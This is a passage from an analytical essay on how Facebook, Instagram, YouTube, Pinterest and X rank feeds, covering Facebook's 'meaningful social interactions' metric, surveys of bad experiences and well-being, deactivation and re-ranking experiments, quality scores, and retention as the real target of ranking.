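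Facebook made the largest correction in August 2021, when it announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. In a blunter internal description quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the company wrote that "We take away all weight" that a post gains from predicted comments and shares. For political posts, Facebook no longer treated a comment as evidence of a meaningful interaction. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. User surveys had also encouraged the company to show less politics, as had criticism of its role in the protests that led to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January.

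### A well-being metric or engagement with new weights

MSI is arguably a well-being metric. It drew on research about well-being, and its closeness factor reflects both that research and what 69,000 people told Facebook. The company also accepted a loss of viewing time, which it would have avoided if it cared only about attention.

But every term in the formula counts an action a user takes on an item, which is the definition of engagement. The closeness factor changes how much an action counts, but does not measure whether the action did anyone any good. Some of the evidence behind the weights concerned how much people would post in future, and the *Big Levers* plan lists MSI among Facebook's "core growth metrics", along with the number of sessions. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), a review of evidence on feed ranking, also uses the label "Engagement (MSI)" in describing a Facebook experiment.

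Facebook's decisions are stronger evidence of what MSI was for than its labels are. The company kept MSI as a goal after a survey of 100,000 people found no gain in well-being, and Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of MSI in exchange for less harmful content. If Facebook had been using MSI as a stand-in for well-being, it would have had reason to revise the metric after the survey and to let it fall when that protected users. MSI was an engagement metric that favoured conversation over viewing and friends over strangers. The company drew those preferences from well-being research but did not use well-being to judge the results.

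The history might have been different if Facebook had given closeness, the part its survey supported best, more weight in the formula. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) described a step in that direction. The company had begun asking people to list their closest friends, and it used the answers to improve its guesses about whose posts each person most wanted to see. It had previously based those guesses on signals such as mutual friends and how often two people interacted.

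### Friends' posts and recommended video

Favouring friends' posts only works if friends post, and one Facebook employee suspected that ranking itself had made personal posts rarer. In a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, the employee argued that a good ranker hides the posts of people one has little in common with, so accepting a friend request has little downside. People then add friends they barely know, and a friend request comes to mean that the other person might one day share something interesting, rather than "I care about you". People have less reason to share personal news with an audience like that. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the employee offered an argument about causes, not an experiment that isolates them. If the argument is right,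 putting friends' posts higher in the feed is a response to a shortage of personal posts that ranking helped to create.

Facebook soon lost enthusiasm for MSI. By early 2019 its ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", and that improving the ranking of public content would work better. Only about a year earlier, Mosseri had announced that Facebook would prioritise posts from friends and family over public content.

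The closeness factor in the old formula changes the order of a feed only when some candidates come from friends and others do not. If every candidate is a recommended video by a stranger, all the scores are multiplied by 0.3 and the order stays the same. The videos are then ranked by a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and shares, which is much like the value functions of other platforms.

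Parts of MSI survive in Facebook's present system, but the overall aim has become broader. Feed still predicts, among many other things, how many further comments a post will attract if the user comments on it, which closely resembles the downstream term. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a process of picking about 500 posts, predicting how relevant and valuable each will be to the user, and trying to balance different types of post. When Meta wrote about improving Reels in January 2026, it had chosen to ask viewers how well a video matched their interests. Viewers can answer that without knowing who made the video or wanting to talk to anyone about it.

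## Well-being and content quality as measures

Facebook asked 100,000 people about their general well-being and found that MSI had not changed it. The question covered their whole lives, of which Facebook was a small part. Companies also ask narrower questions, and they score posts without asking anyone. Arguments about whether a feed is good for people often conflate these measures.

| Measure | Example | What it describes |
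|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the product | A rating of today's visit to YouTube | A person's opinion of the service |
| Bad experiences | Whether someone bullied you there in the past week | Particular events |
| General well-being | How often you felt cheerful in the past two weeks | A person's life as a whole |
| Quality | A clickbait or spam score | An item, whoever sees it |

The four measures can all be accurate and still disagree. A teenager may enjoy using Instagram, receive a cruel comment there, and feel miserable all month because her parents are separating. Her favourite video may be copied from somebody else, which would lower its quality score. A ranking change that kept her from seeing the comment would improve the measure of bad experiences but might not change the other three.

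### Surveys of bad experiences

Meta tracked bad experiences on Facebook and Instagram with a survey called TRIPS, short for "tracking reach of integrity problems survey". Internal documents from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, list problems such as bullying, nudity, misinformation, impersonation and links to pages with too many advertisements. Users said which of these problems they had encountered in the past seven days, and Meta calculated the share of people who reported each one.

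A classifier cannot replace these answers. The same teasing remark may be friendly from a cousin and frightening from an ex-boyfriend, but a classifier given only the text will score both the same.

Instagram later built a broader survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). TRIPS focused on experiences that break Meta's rules, according to an internal description reproduced by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity. Instagram's staff also wanted to include other causes of bad experiences, so they compiled a list of issues from everything users had told the company and asked a random sample about the top 22. They planned to track the results every six months. The sample included almost 240,000 Instagram users, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, summarizes papers from lawsuits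 against Meta.

The table shows what the youngest users reported in 2021. The first, second and fourth figures are for under-16s and come from the Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023). The other two are for ages 13 to 15 and come from a court filing described in Tech Digest's *1 in 5 teens report unwanted nudity on Instagram*.

| Experience | Share reporting it |
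|---|---|
| Saw hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity | 26% |
| Felt worse about themselves after viewing others' posts | More than 20% |
| Saw nudity or sexual images they did not want to see | 19% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | About 8% |

Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the nudity figure came from users' answers, not a review of posts, and that the survey had not precisely defined an unwanted advance. Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, said in a 2025 deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic" and that the company generally does not share their results. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026) quotes the deposition.

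Mosseri's objection has some merit. Respondents may disagree about whether a clumsy compliment is an unwanted advance, and people misremember whether something happened six days ago or ten. But a review of posts counts views, whereas the survey counts people, and the results can be very different. If one view in 5,000 is of a post that breaks the rules, and these posts are distributed at random, someone who sees 200 posts a day has a 24 percent chance of seeing at least one of them in a week. A company could truthfully report that 99.98 percent of that week's views were clean even though about a quarter of its users saw something that broke its rules.

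In documents he gave to the US Senate, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar (2023) warned that the columns for separate age groups in his table of survey results are unadjusted. The survey had two parts, and only people who reported some bad experience in the first went on to the second. If 500 out of 1,000 teenagers go on and 100 of them report a particular problem, the rate is 20 percent of those who continued but 10 percent of all 1,000. The Journal's figures appear to account for this, since it reports that a reassessment lowered the initial figures.

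Ranking changes can affect what users report experiencing. Lowering the rank of posts flagged by a nudity classifier should almost automatically reduce the number of people who say they saw nudity. Bullying is harder to reduce, but in a 2020 experiment Instagram found that it was less severe, though no less common, among users who received recent product changes than in a holdout group. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works." It said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but could hardly change general well-being.

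### Why general well-being is hard to train on

An answer about well-being, like a return visit, doesn't show which posts contributed to it, so it can't be used to label individual items for a survey prediction model. The WHO-5, a standard index, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. Sleep, work and arguments with relatives during that time also affect the answers.

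Engineers could instead compare two whole ranking systems and keep the one whose users feel better. But the differences are small, and small differences take a great many people to detect. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 16 is a rounded version of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of 0.05 requires 6,400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.01 requires 160,000, because an effect one-fifth the size takes twenty-five times as many people.

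If 2 percent of users respond, a company would have to show the question to 8 million users in each group to detect an effect of 0.01. It can reduce this number by asking the same people before and after the change. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer roughly halves the required sample, since 1 − 0.7² is about 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift well-being, polarization and other broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A team that tests a new feature for two weeks is unlikely to detect any effect on these outcomes.

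### What happens when people leave

One way to judge whether 0.05 is a small effect is to compare it with the effect of quitting a platform altogether. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which academics and Meta researchers ran together before the 2020 US election. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to deactivate for the first week only, so that everyone experienced deactivation. Afterwards both groups said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

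Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as mindfulness training have an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations.

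Other apps took up about three-quarters of the time people freed by leaving Facebook and all of the time they freed by leaving Instagram, so the experiment largely compares these platforms with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and they may differ from those who ignored the invitation.

A ranking change could in principle improve well-being by more than 0.06, because leaving Facebook also removes whatever people value there. If upsetting posts lower users' well-being by 0.10 and news from friends raises it by 0.04, leaving improves it by 0.06, while a ranker that removed only the upsetting posts would improve it by 0.10. Nobody has shown that such a ranker is possible. The experiment does show that the effect of a minor adjustment would be hard to measure. Detecting an effect a tenth as large as that of leaving Facebook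 would take more than 440,000 people per group.

Instagram tested one such adjustment by hiding the number of likes on posts. According to an internal study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, this reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent and had no effect on general well-being. When users had to switch the feature on, 0.72 percent of them hid their like counts, compared with 35 percent who left them hidden when it was on by default.

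### Vulnerable groups and social effects

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a ranking change lowered the well-being of 5 percent of users by half a standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations. Detecting that drop would take 25,600 people per group. If the company could identify the vulnerable users in advance and test them separately, 64 per group would be enough.

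Allcott and colleagues found a hint of this on Instagram. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving the platform improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other combination of age and sex. This fits public concern about Instagram's effect on young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. On Facebook, people over 35 benefited most from leaving.

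Some engineers already focus on the people most affected. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on a change to YouTube's recommender meant to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5 percent of users who saw the most of it. At their workshop, participants from several platforms said they often saw large differences between countries, between age groups, and between heavy and light users, while others said most ranking changes had about the same proportional effect on everyone.

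Experiments on individuals also miss effects that arise only when everyone's feed changes. A student who quits Instagram on her own may miss party invitations, but if her whole class quits, someone will send the invitations another way. Quitting alone could therefore look less beneficial than quitting together. Allcott and colleagues compare their result with a study of Facebook's spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when whole campuses gained access at once. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40 percent more than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. Social effects could explain the gap, but so could differences in the users' ages or in the product, which had no news feed then.

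These objections are good reasons not to read a null result as proof that feeds are harmless. But they don't make well-being easier to optimise, because engineers cannot tell which ranking changes reduce a harm that experiments cannot detect.

### Quality scores and what they correlate with

Quality metrics avoid the shortage of data because a company can score every post without surveying viewers. Some scores come from paid raters, some from classifiers trained on the raters' decisions, and some from simple rules. For example, YouTube predicts whether a video is "sensationalistic tabloid content", and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook's "click gap" was based on how much organic traffic a website received.

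Many participants in the workshop had found that quality and engagement conflict. In 2020 Facebook compared posts' reach with survey answers on whether the posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach were rated "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often. A year earlier, Facebook had found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans, mainly by copying material that had already proved engaging.

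The correlation is harder to establish than these examples suggest, because a ranked feed distorts it. For example, posts might have unrelated scores from 0 to 10 for engagement and quality, and a feed might show only posts whose two scores total at least 12. A post with a quality score of 3 would then need an engagement score of at least 9 to appear, while a post with a quality score of 9 would need only 3. Anyone who studied only the feed would conclude that low-quality posts are more engaging, although the two scores are unrelated across all posts.

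Comparing whole feeds can distort the results in the other direction. Moving users to a chronological feed in 2020 raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The change removed the ordinary feeds' quality terms as well as their engagement predictions, so the increase does not by itself show that engagement ranking favours quality.

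Quality scores agree better with surveys. When Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to rank political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 percent over 15 days. Some of this agreement is by design, though. Platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality metrics. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose "good for the world" for that reason. A company can then use an innocuous question to justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote, so the match is weak evidence that users independently share its standards.

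A Facebook test from 2022 is more persuasive because it started from a third kind of signal, small gestures of dislike such as pressing the X in the corner of a post. The company trained a model on these gestures and used its predictions in ranking. Favourable answers to the "worth your time" question rose by 3.3 percent, and inflammatory viral content became 8 to 10 percent less common.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

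A company can also estimate a post's quality from who engages with it. If only one political camp likes a post, the likes may reflect loyalty, but this is less likely when both camps approve. In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, with less bullying and more helpful and respectful language. Twitter used a similar principle in Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to tweets. Twitter's researchers found that notes approved by people who usually disagree scored higher for helpfulness and accuracy.

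A simple way to calculate such a score is to take the lower of the two camps' ratings. A post that Democrats rate 5 out of 5 and Republicans rate 1 gets a score of 1, while a post that both rate 3 gets a score of 3. Averaging would give both posts a 3. The method needs a relevant division between users, which exists in politics but mostly not for topics like recipes. It may also give low scores to true statements that one side dislikes, since agreement is only a proxy for quality.

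### Pinterest's alternative to views

Pinterest has promoted alternatives to plain engagement more openly than any other large platform. Its users collect images of, for example, recipes and furniture, and it has a commercial reason to present itself as calmer than its rivals. Pinterest's *A better internet is possible* says that the company tunes its ranking for "inspired actions", especially saves, rather than for views alone. The company claims that the top results then become step-by-step guides and self-care ideas instead of "gross-out videos or conspiracy theories".

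A save is still a user action, so this part of the policy replaces one kind of engagement with a more deliberate kind. The change resembles YouTube's move from clicks to watch time. It may well improve the feed, but Pinterest still infers value from behaviour.

Pinterest went further in its *Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals*, produced with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety. According to MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals*, the guide covers in-app surveys and independent assessments of content quality. It came out of the same collaboration as the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom worked at Pinterest, so the two documents should count as one source.

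Pinterest has also combined surveys and quality scores in a single model. Kapil, Giemza and colleagues, most of them engineers at the company, present this as a way to correct the bias of recommenders trained on engagement. The method, according to TheNote's summary of *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*, begins by asking users to rate images. A model then learns from pairs of images which one people rate higher. In the usual form of this technique, each image receives a score s, and

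P(people prefer A to B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

where σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, the model expects people to prefer it 73 percent of the time. The model's input is an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the picture, so it can score a new image that nobody has rated.

Pinterest's model uses a few survey answers to estimate the quality of every image in the catalogue. Each image gets the same score for every viewer, so the metric doesn't reflect differences between viewers. It also measures only visual quality, so a beautifully lit photograph that promotes a dangerous diet could score very well.

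### Re-ranking feeds from outside

Researchers outside the companies cannot alter a platform's ranker, but they can use a browser extension to rearrange a feed before the user sees it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did this on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as polarizing. After three days of ordinary use, the extension spent a week moving these posts far down some participants' feeds and adding more of them to other participants' feeds, while control groups kept their normal feeds.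 In all, 1,256 Americans completed the study.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Cutting exposure to polarizing posts by 91 percent left participants 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, while increasing exposure left participants 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate a change of about two degrees with three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. In short surveys within the feed, participants who saw fewer polarizing posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, but the emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

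People who saw fewer polarizing posts reshared 0.46 percent of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74 percent in the control group, and liked 4.15 percent, compared with 4.96 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that any effect on engagement was probably small. That conclusion is open to doubt because the resharing rate was more than a third lower, a difference that a platform would not consider small if it were real.

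*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment. The team chose three new ranking methods through a competition, added two of its own, and tested all five at once on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking as a control group, and the rest used altered feeds on desktop computers for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with asterisks marking results significant at the 5 percent level. A negative number is an improvement in the polarization column but a worsening in the other two.

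| What the ranker did | Polarization | Experience of the platforms | General well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
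| Added reliable news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The experience column combines answers to four questions about the past two weeks, such as whether people had made a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them badly. Experience worsened under every ranker. Both overall changes were small, but the statistical evidence is stronger for the decline in experience than for the fall in polarization. Stray and colleagues suspect that experience worsened because news upset people and because the rankers replaced political posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow.

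The polarization result is modest evidence on its own. The team tested ten main outcomes. If none had changed and all were independent, there would still be about a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, which was not quite significant by itself. But all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found a shift of similar size with a different method.

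The experiment could reliably detect a change in well-being of about 0.05 standard deviations, so it rules out large effects but not the small ones that ranking usually produces. To achieve this sensitivity, the team approached more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment.

Four of the five rankers reduced use of Facebook by 0.3 to 0.5 minutes a day, from an average of about 5.5, and increased use of X by 0.15 to 0.5 minutes, from about 3. The fifth, which looked for appeal to both parties, did not reduce Facebook use and cut time on X by half a minute. The paper also gives an average for all five rankers, but it reports identical figures for the first two alone, so the separate estimates are safer to use. They suggest that X's own ranking did not maximize the time these users spent on the platform, at least on desktop computers.

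Both experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so neither could measure how politicians and journalists would respond if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. Facebook's experience with MSI suggests their response could matter more than the direct effect on readers.

### Targets, demotions and guardrails

Most platforms give quality metrics substantial weight in ranking, but usually to adjust predictions personalised to each user. A ranker that maximised quality alone would show everyone the same posts, so companies tend to use quality metrics to push down spam, clickbait and material close to breaking their rules. Even Facebook's "good for the world" survey question was "meant to support demotion models", according to an internal document.

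Surveys of bad experiences suit slower decisions, such as setting a team's goals. Instagram designed BEEF to measure progress every half-year, and a team can aim to lower the rate of bullying over that period. A company could hardly make minimising bad experiences its only objective, because an empty feed would achieve a perfect score. It also needs a measure of what the feed is meant to provide.

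General well-being and overall satisfaction could in principle be guardrails on each launch, but they would protect users only if the company could detect harm with them. A Facebook document from 2020 describes measures of users' sentiment towards the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". If a new feature lowers well-being by 0.01 standard deviations and the company surveys 6,400 people in each group, the test has only about an 8 percent chance of detecting the harm, so the feature will almost certainly launch. Ten such features would lower well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, a larger change than the increase from leaving Facebook. The company could detect this total with only 1,600 people in each group by comparing users who had all ten features with a holdout group that had none, but it would then have to work out which features to withdraw.

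## Retention as the test for other signals

It can take hundreds of thousands of survey answers to detect a small change in well-being. A company's logs already record whether each user opened the app the next day, so the company can compare return rates between the two groups in any A/B test without a survey. Retention has therefore become the usual test for other signals, and companies add a survey answer or quality score to the ranker if people come back more often when it is used.

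### Engagement as a means to an end

Tom Cunningham, the first author of the workshop paper, goes further and argues that platform leaders care most about long-run retention, and about engagement mainly because it leads to retention. In his view, they would give up a lot of engagement to gain daily users, and would accept fewer daily users now if they were confident of having more later. This is hard to see from outside because most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction. Teams often have engagement targets, but he thinks this is mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

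Facebook's handling of MSI fits Cunningham's account, since its ranking team lost interest in the metric once pursuing it no longer increased sessions. Cunningham also points out that most listed platforms report their number of active users to investors every quarter, and that he knew of none that published total engagement.

If retention is the goal, it should determine the weights in the value function. Suppose a ranker has two signals for each post, predicted engagement and a quality score, both measured in standard deviations. Let a be the correlation between engagement and a post's effect on whether the user returns, b the same correlation for quality, and c the correlation between engagement and quality. Ordinary regression then gives the best weights:

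engagement weight = (a − bc) / (1 − c²)

quality weight = (b − ac) / (1 − c²)

With invented values of a = 0.30, b = 0.05 and c = −0.40, the weights are 0.38 for engagement and 0.20 for quality. Although quality's correlation with return is only a sixth as large, it gets more than half as much weight as engagement because the two signals are negatively correlated. Low-quality posts tend to be engaging, which hides some of the damage they do to retention, and the quality term corrects for this.

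No company can observe a or b directly, because nobody sees what a single post did to a person's habits. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed way to estimate the best weights. Experiments to estimate them would have to be large, long and numerous, and in past data the effects of posts are mixed up with differences between the people who saw them. Workshop participants did agree that, as a rough pattern, more active engagement tends to be worth more for retention. A long comment counts for more than a short one, and bookmarking a post or following its author is an especially good sign.

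Cunningham allows exceptions to his claim. A comment benefits the person who receives it as well as the person who writes it, so a platform may accept slightly lower retention among the users in an experiment to get more comments. Platforms also demote nudity, abuse and extreme politics even when they lose users by doing so, partly from conscience and partly because of advertisers, regulators and the press. His claim is also only about what companies want, not about whether returning users are better off.

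### Habit and the lack of an alternative

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self opens the app whenever the visit is worth more than the alternative. Retention would then be a much better proxy than session length, but it would still show only whether a visit's net value was above zero. In the earlier example, users with net values of 10, 6 and 1 would all keep coming back. The platform would lose them only when that value fell to zero, so a feed could become much worse before retention dropped.

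Retention is an even weaker proxy if people open the app without reflecting on whether they want to. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. The deactivation experiment partly supports this objection. Its participants used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day, yet those who stayed away for six weeks felt slightly better. Their frequent use was therefore not a sign that Facebook improved their mood, although they may have lost other things they valued by leaving, such as news from friends.

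The objection applies differently to an A/B test, because random assignment gives both groups the same mix of old habits and the same number of people who stay because their child's football team organises everything in a Facebook group. Neither can explain a difference in retention between the groups. People who can't leave make the test less sensitive, because they return whatever the feed shows them. A difference could still mean that the new feed creates stronger habits rather than that it is a better product, and the return rate alone cannot be used to tell which.

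Retention is probably better at detecting disappointment than compulsive watching. In Zou and colleagues' second survey, 70 percent of respondents said they would eventually stop using a platform that kept recommending content that looked interesting but wasn't. The respondents were mostly members of a Chinese software developers' community, and they were predicting their own behaviour. Still, people who feel cheated by clickbait have a reason to leave, while people who can't stop watching don't, at least until they step back and reconsider the habit.

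### What happens without engagement ranking

The best evidence that engagement ranking increases use comes from experiments that replaced it with a chronological feed. The table combines the public results that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Experiment | Period | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent down 3%, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 20% on average |
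| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 10% on average |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Several years | About 38% fewer tweets seen per day |

All four results show lower use with a chronological feed, and the long-running Twitter group suggests that use does not recover as people get used to it. But these figures measure time and views, not retention. Someone who visits every day but stays for five minutes instead of ten counts as fully retained. The evidence on return visits comes from the workshop, where several platforms said that users in their long-term chronological groups also came back substantially less. Cunningham puts the typical loss of daily users in single-digit percentages, much smaller than the loss of time.

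Academics and Meta researchers ran the 2020 experiments together during the US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report that the users who consented to take part also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Polarization, political knowledge and the other main attitudes did not change significantly over the three months. Fortune (2023) reported that much of the time people saved went to TikTok, YouTube and other sites, so these users had alternatives, though largely other recommender systems.

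The 20 percent drop may not be due to engagement ranking alone, because the experiments changed more than that. The ordinary feeds also contained quality terms and many other adjustments. Tech Policy Press, a site about technology and democracy, points out that Facebook's internal studies had led it to weaken some of its engagement incentives; for example, it cut the points for emoji reactions in both 2018 and 2020. The chronological feeds typically kept some quality filters and rules about variety. Twitter's chronological group saw about 8 percent more "marginally abusive" tweets as a share of what they viewed, which could reflect the loss of quality terms as easily as the loss of engagement predictions.

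The experiments show that people use a personalised feed more than a chronological one, but not that engagement is the best basis for personalising it. A chronological feed is a weak baseline because its order doesn't depend on which of the 300 accounts a person follows they care about today. A cleaner experiment would keep every quality term and remove only the engagement predictions. A more useful one would replace those predictions with another signal specific to the viewer, such as predicted survey answers.

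### Losses at three weeks and gains at three months

Experiments on quality terms show why companies that care about retention need to be patient. Facebook ranked the feeds of one group of users, which it called the "minimal integrity holdout", with fewer of these terms. These users were more active than others after a month, when they viewed about 0.4 percent more posts, but less active after two years. Removing two terms mattered most, one that demoted clickbait and one that demoted links to ad farms, which are sites built mainly to display advertisements.

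YouTube saw the same pattern in reverse when it demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above the holdout group's.

A company that judged both changes after two or three weeks would have abandoned Facebook's clickbait penalty and YouTube's demotion, and would have lost activity both times. A plausible explanation is that people learn slowly what an app is like, so a misleading headline gets a click today but makes them less inclined to open the app weeks later. Views also fell immediately when YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, but according to the company, retention rose in the long run.

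Neither main example is well documented. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year Facebook result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and give no figure for how much activity fell. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow's account in a book by the investor John Doerr. Goodrow ran the project's engineering side and had reason to be pleased with the outcome. Companies are also more likely to talk about a sacrifice that helped them than one that did not. Participants in the workshop generally believed that many quality terms increase long-run retention. This makes the pattern more credible, but the pattern need not hold for every kind of quality.

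Cunningham himself expects it to fail for what he calls sensitive content, such as abuse, hate speech and very partisan politics. Unlike clickbait, which disappoints the people who click on it, an angry post about the other party may give readers what they came for, and they may visit less often if the platform hides such posts.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests

In 2020 Facebook tested a demotion of that second kind. Its engineers and data scientists used answers to its survey question about whether posts were good or bad for the world to train a model that predicted which posts users would call "bad for the world", and demoted those posts in the feed (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*).

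The first version made objectionable posts less visible but also reduced how often people opened Facebook. According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and this led the team to try something else. The second version demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

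Facebook's spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never makes a change to News Feed "solely" because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, and it is compatible with the internal summary. The team used users' judgement of the posts to decide what to demote, but retention limited how strongly it could demote them, because people had to keep opening the app as often as before.

The outcome also depended on how Facebook measured the loss. A weaker demotion produces a smaller drop in sessions, which a test may miss. Roose and colleagues say the first results came from early tests but do not say how long those tests lasted. If the demoted posts were mostly like clickbait, sessions might have recovered as watch time did at YouTube, in which case Facebook gave up the stronger version too soon. If they were mostly political posts that people enjoyed, the loss could have been permanent.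 A long holdout with the stronger demotion would have shown whether sessions recovered, but no published account mentions one.

Facebook did briefly accept an uncertain downside that November. A few days after the election, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's secret quality scores for news publishers, which made CNN and NPR more visible and partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said Facebook had never planned to make the change permanent.

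### A survey question that predicts return

The "bad for the world" question conflicted with retention, and researchers at Meta later looked for one that would not. Cunningham and colleagues had heard from several platforms that predicted answers to at least one survey question correlated with long-run retention, depending on the question's wording and how the platform defined retention. They knew of no clear public evidence for this, but Bakhshi and colleagues have since published some. They compared Meta's three questions about a video, which covered time, interests and returning, and call the last measure "retentive relevance".

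Their reasoning came from psychology's theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions are among the best predictors of what they do. The other two questions ask for an opinion of the video, while this one asks about a future action. Before using it, the researchers interviewed eight Americans to check that people understood the difference.

They then built a model to predict whether each person would return the next day. People counted as returning only if they watched more recommended videos than the least active 5 percent of active users, which excluded anyone who opened the app by accident. The basic model used 28 days of past behaviour, activity on the same day, what the person did with the video, the video's subject, and personal details such as age. The researchers added one survey answer at a time to see whether the predictions improved. They also ran the test separately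 on "low-signal" users, who had little history on the platform.

| Information used | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Plus "match your interests" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

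Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It cut wrong forecasts from 220 to 170 per 1,000. Among low-signal users, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment.

This is a large gain from one answer about one video, and much of it may come from the first half of the question. A person who has decided to delete the app will say they are "very unlikely" to return for more posts like this one, whatever the post is. Someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" for almost any post. In these cases, the answer predicts return because it reveals the person's plans, which were not available to the basic model, but it reveals little about the video. This helps forecast who will return, but a ranker has to predict which video would make the same person more likely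 to return.

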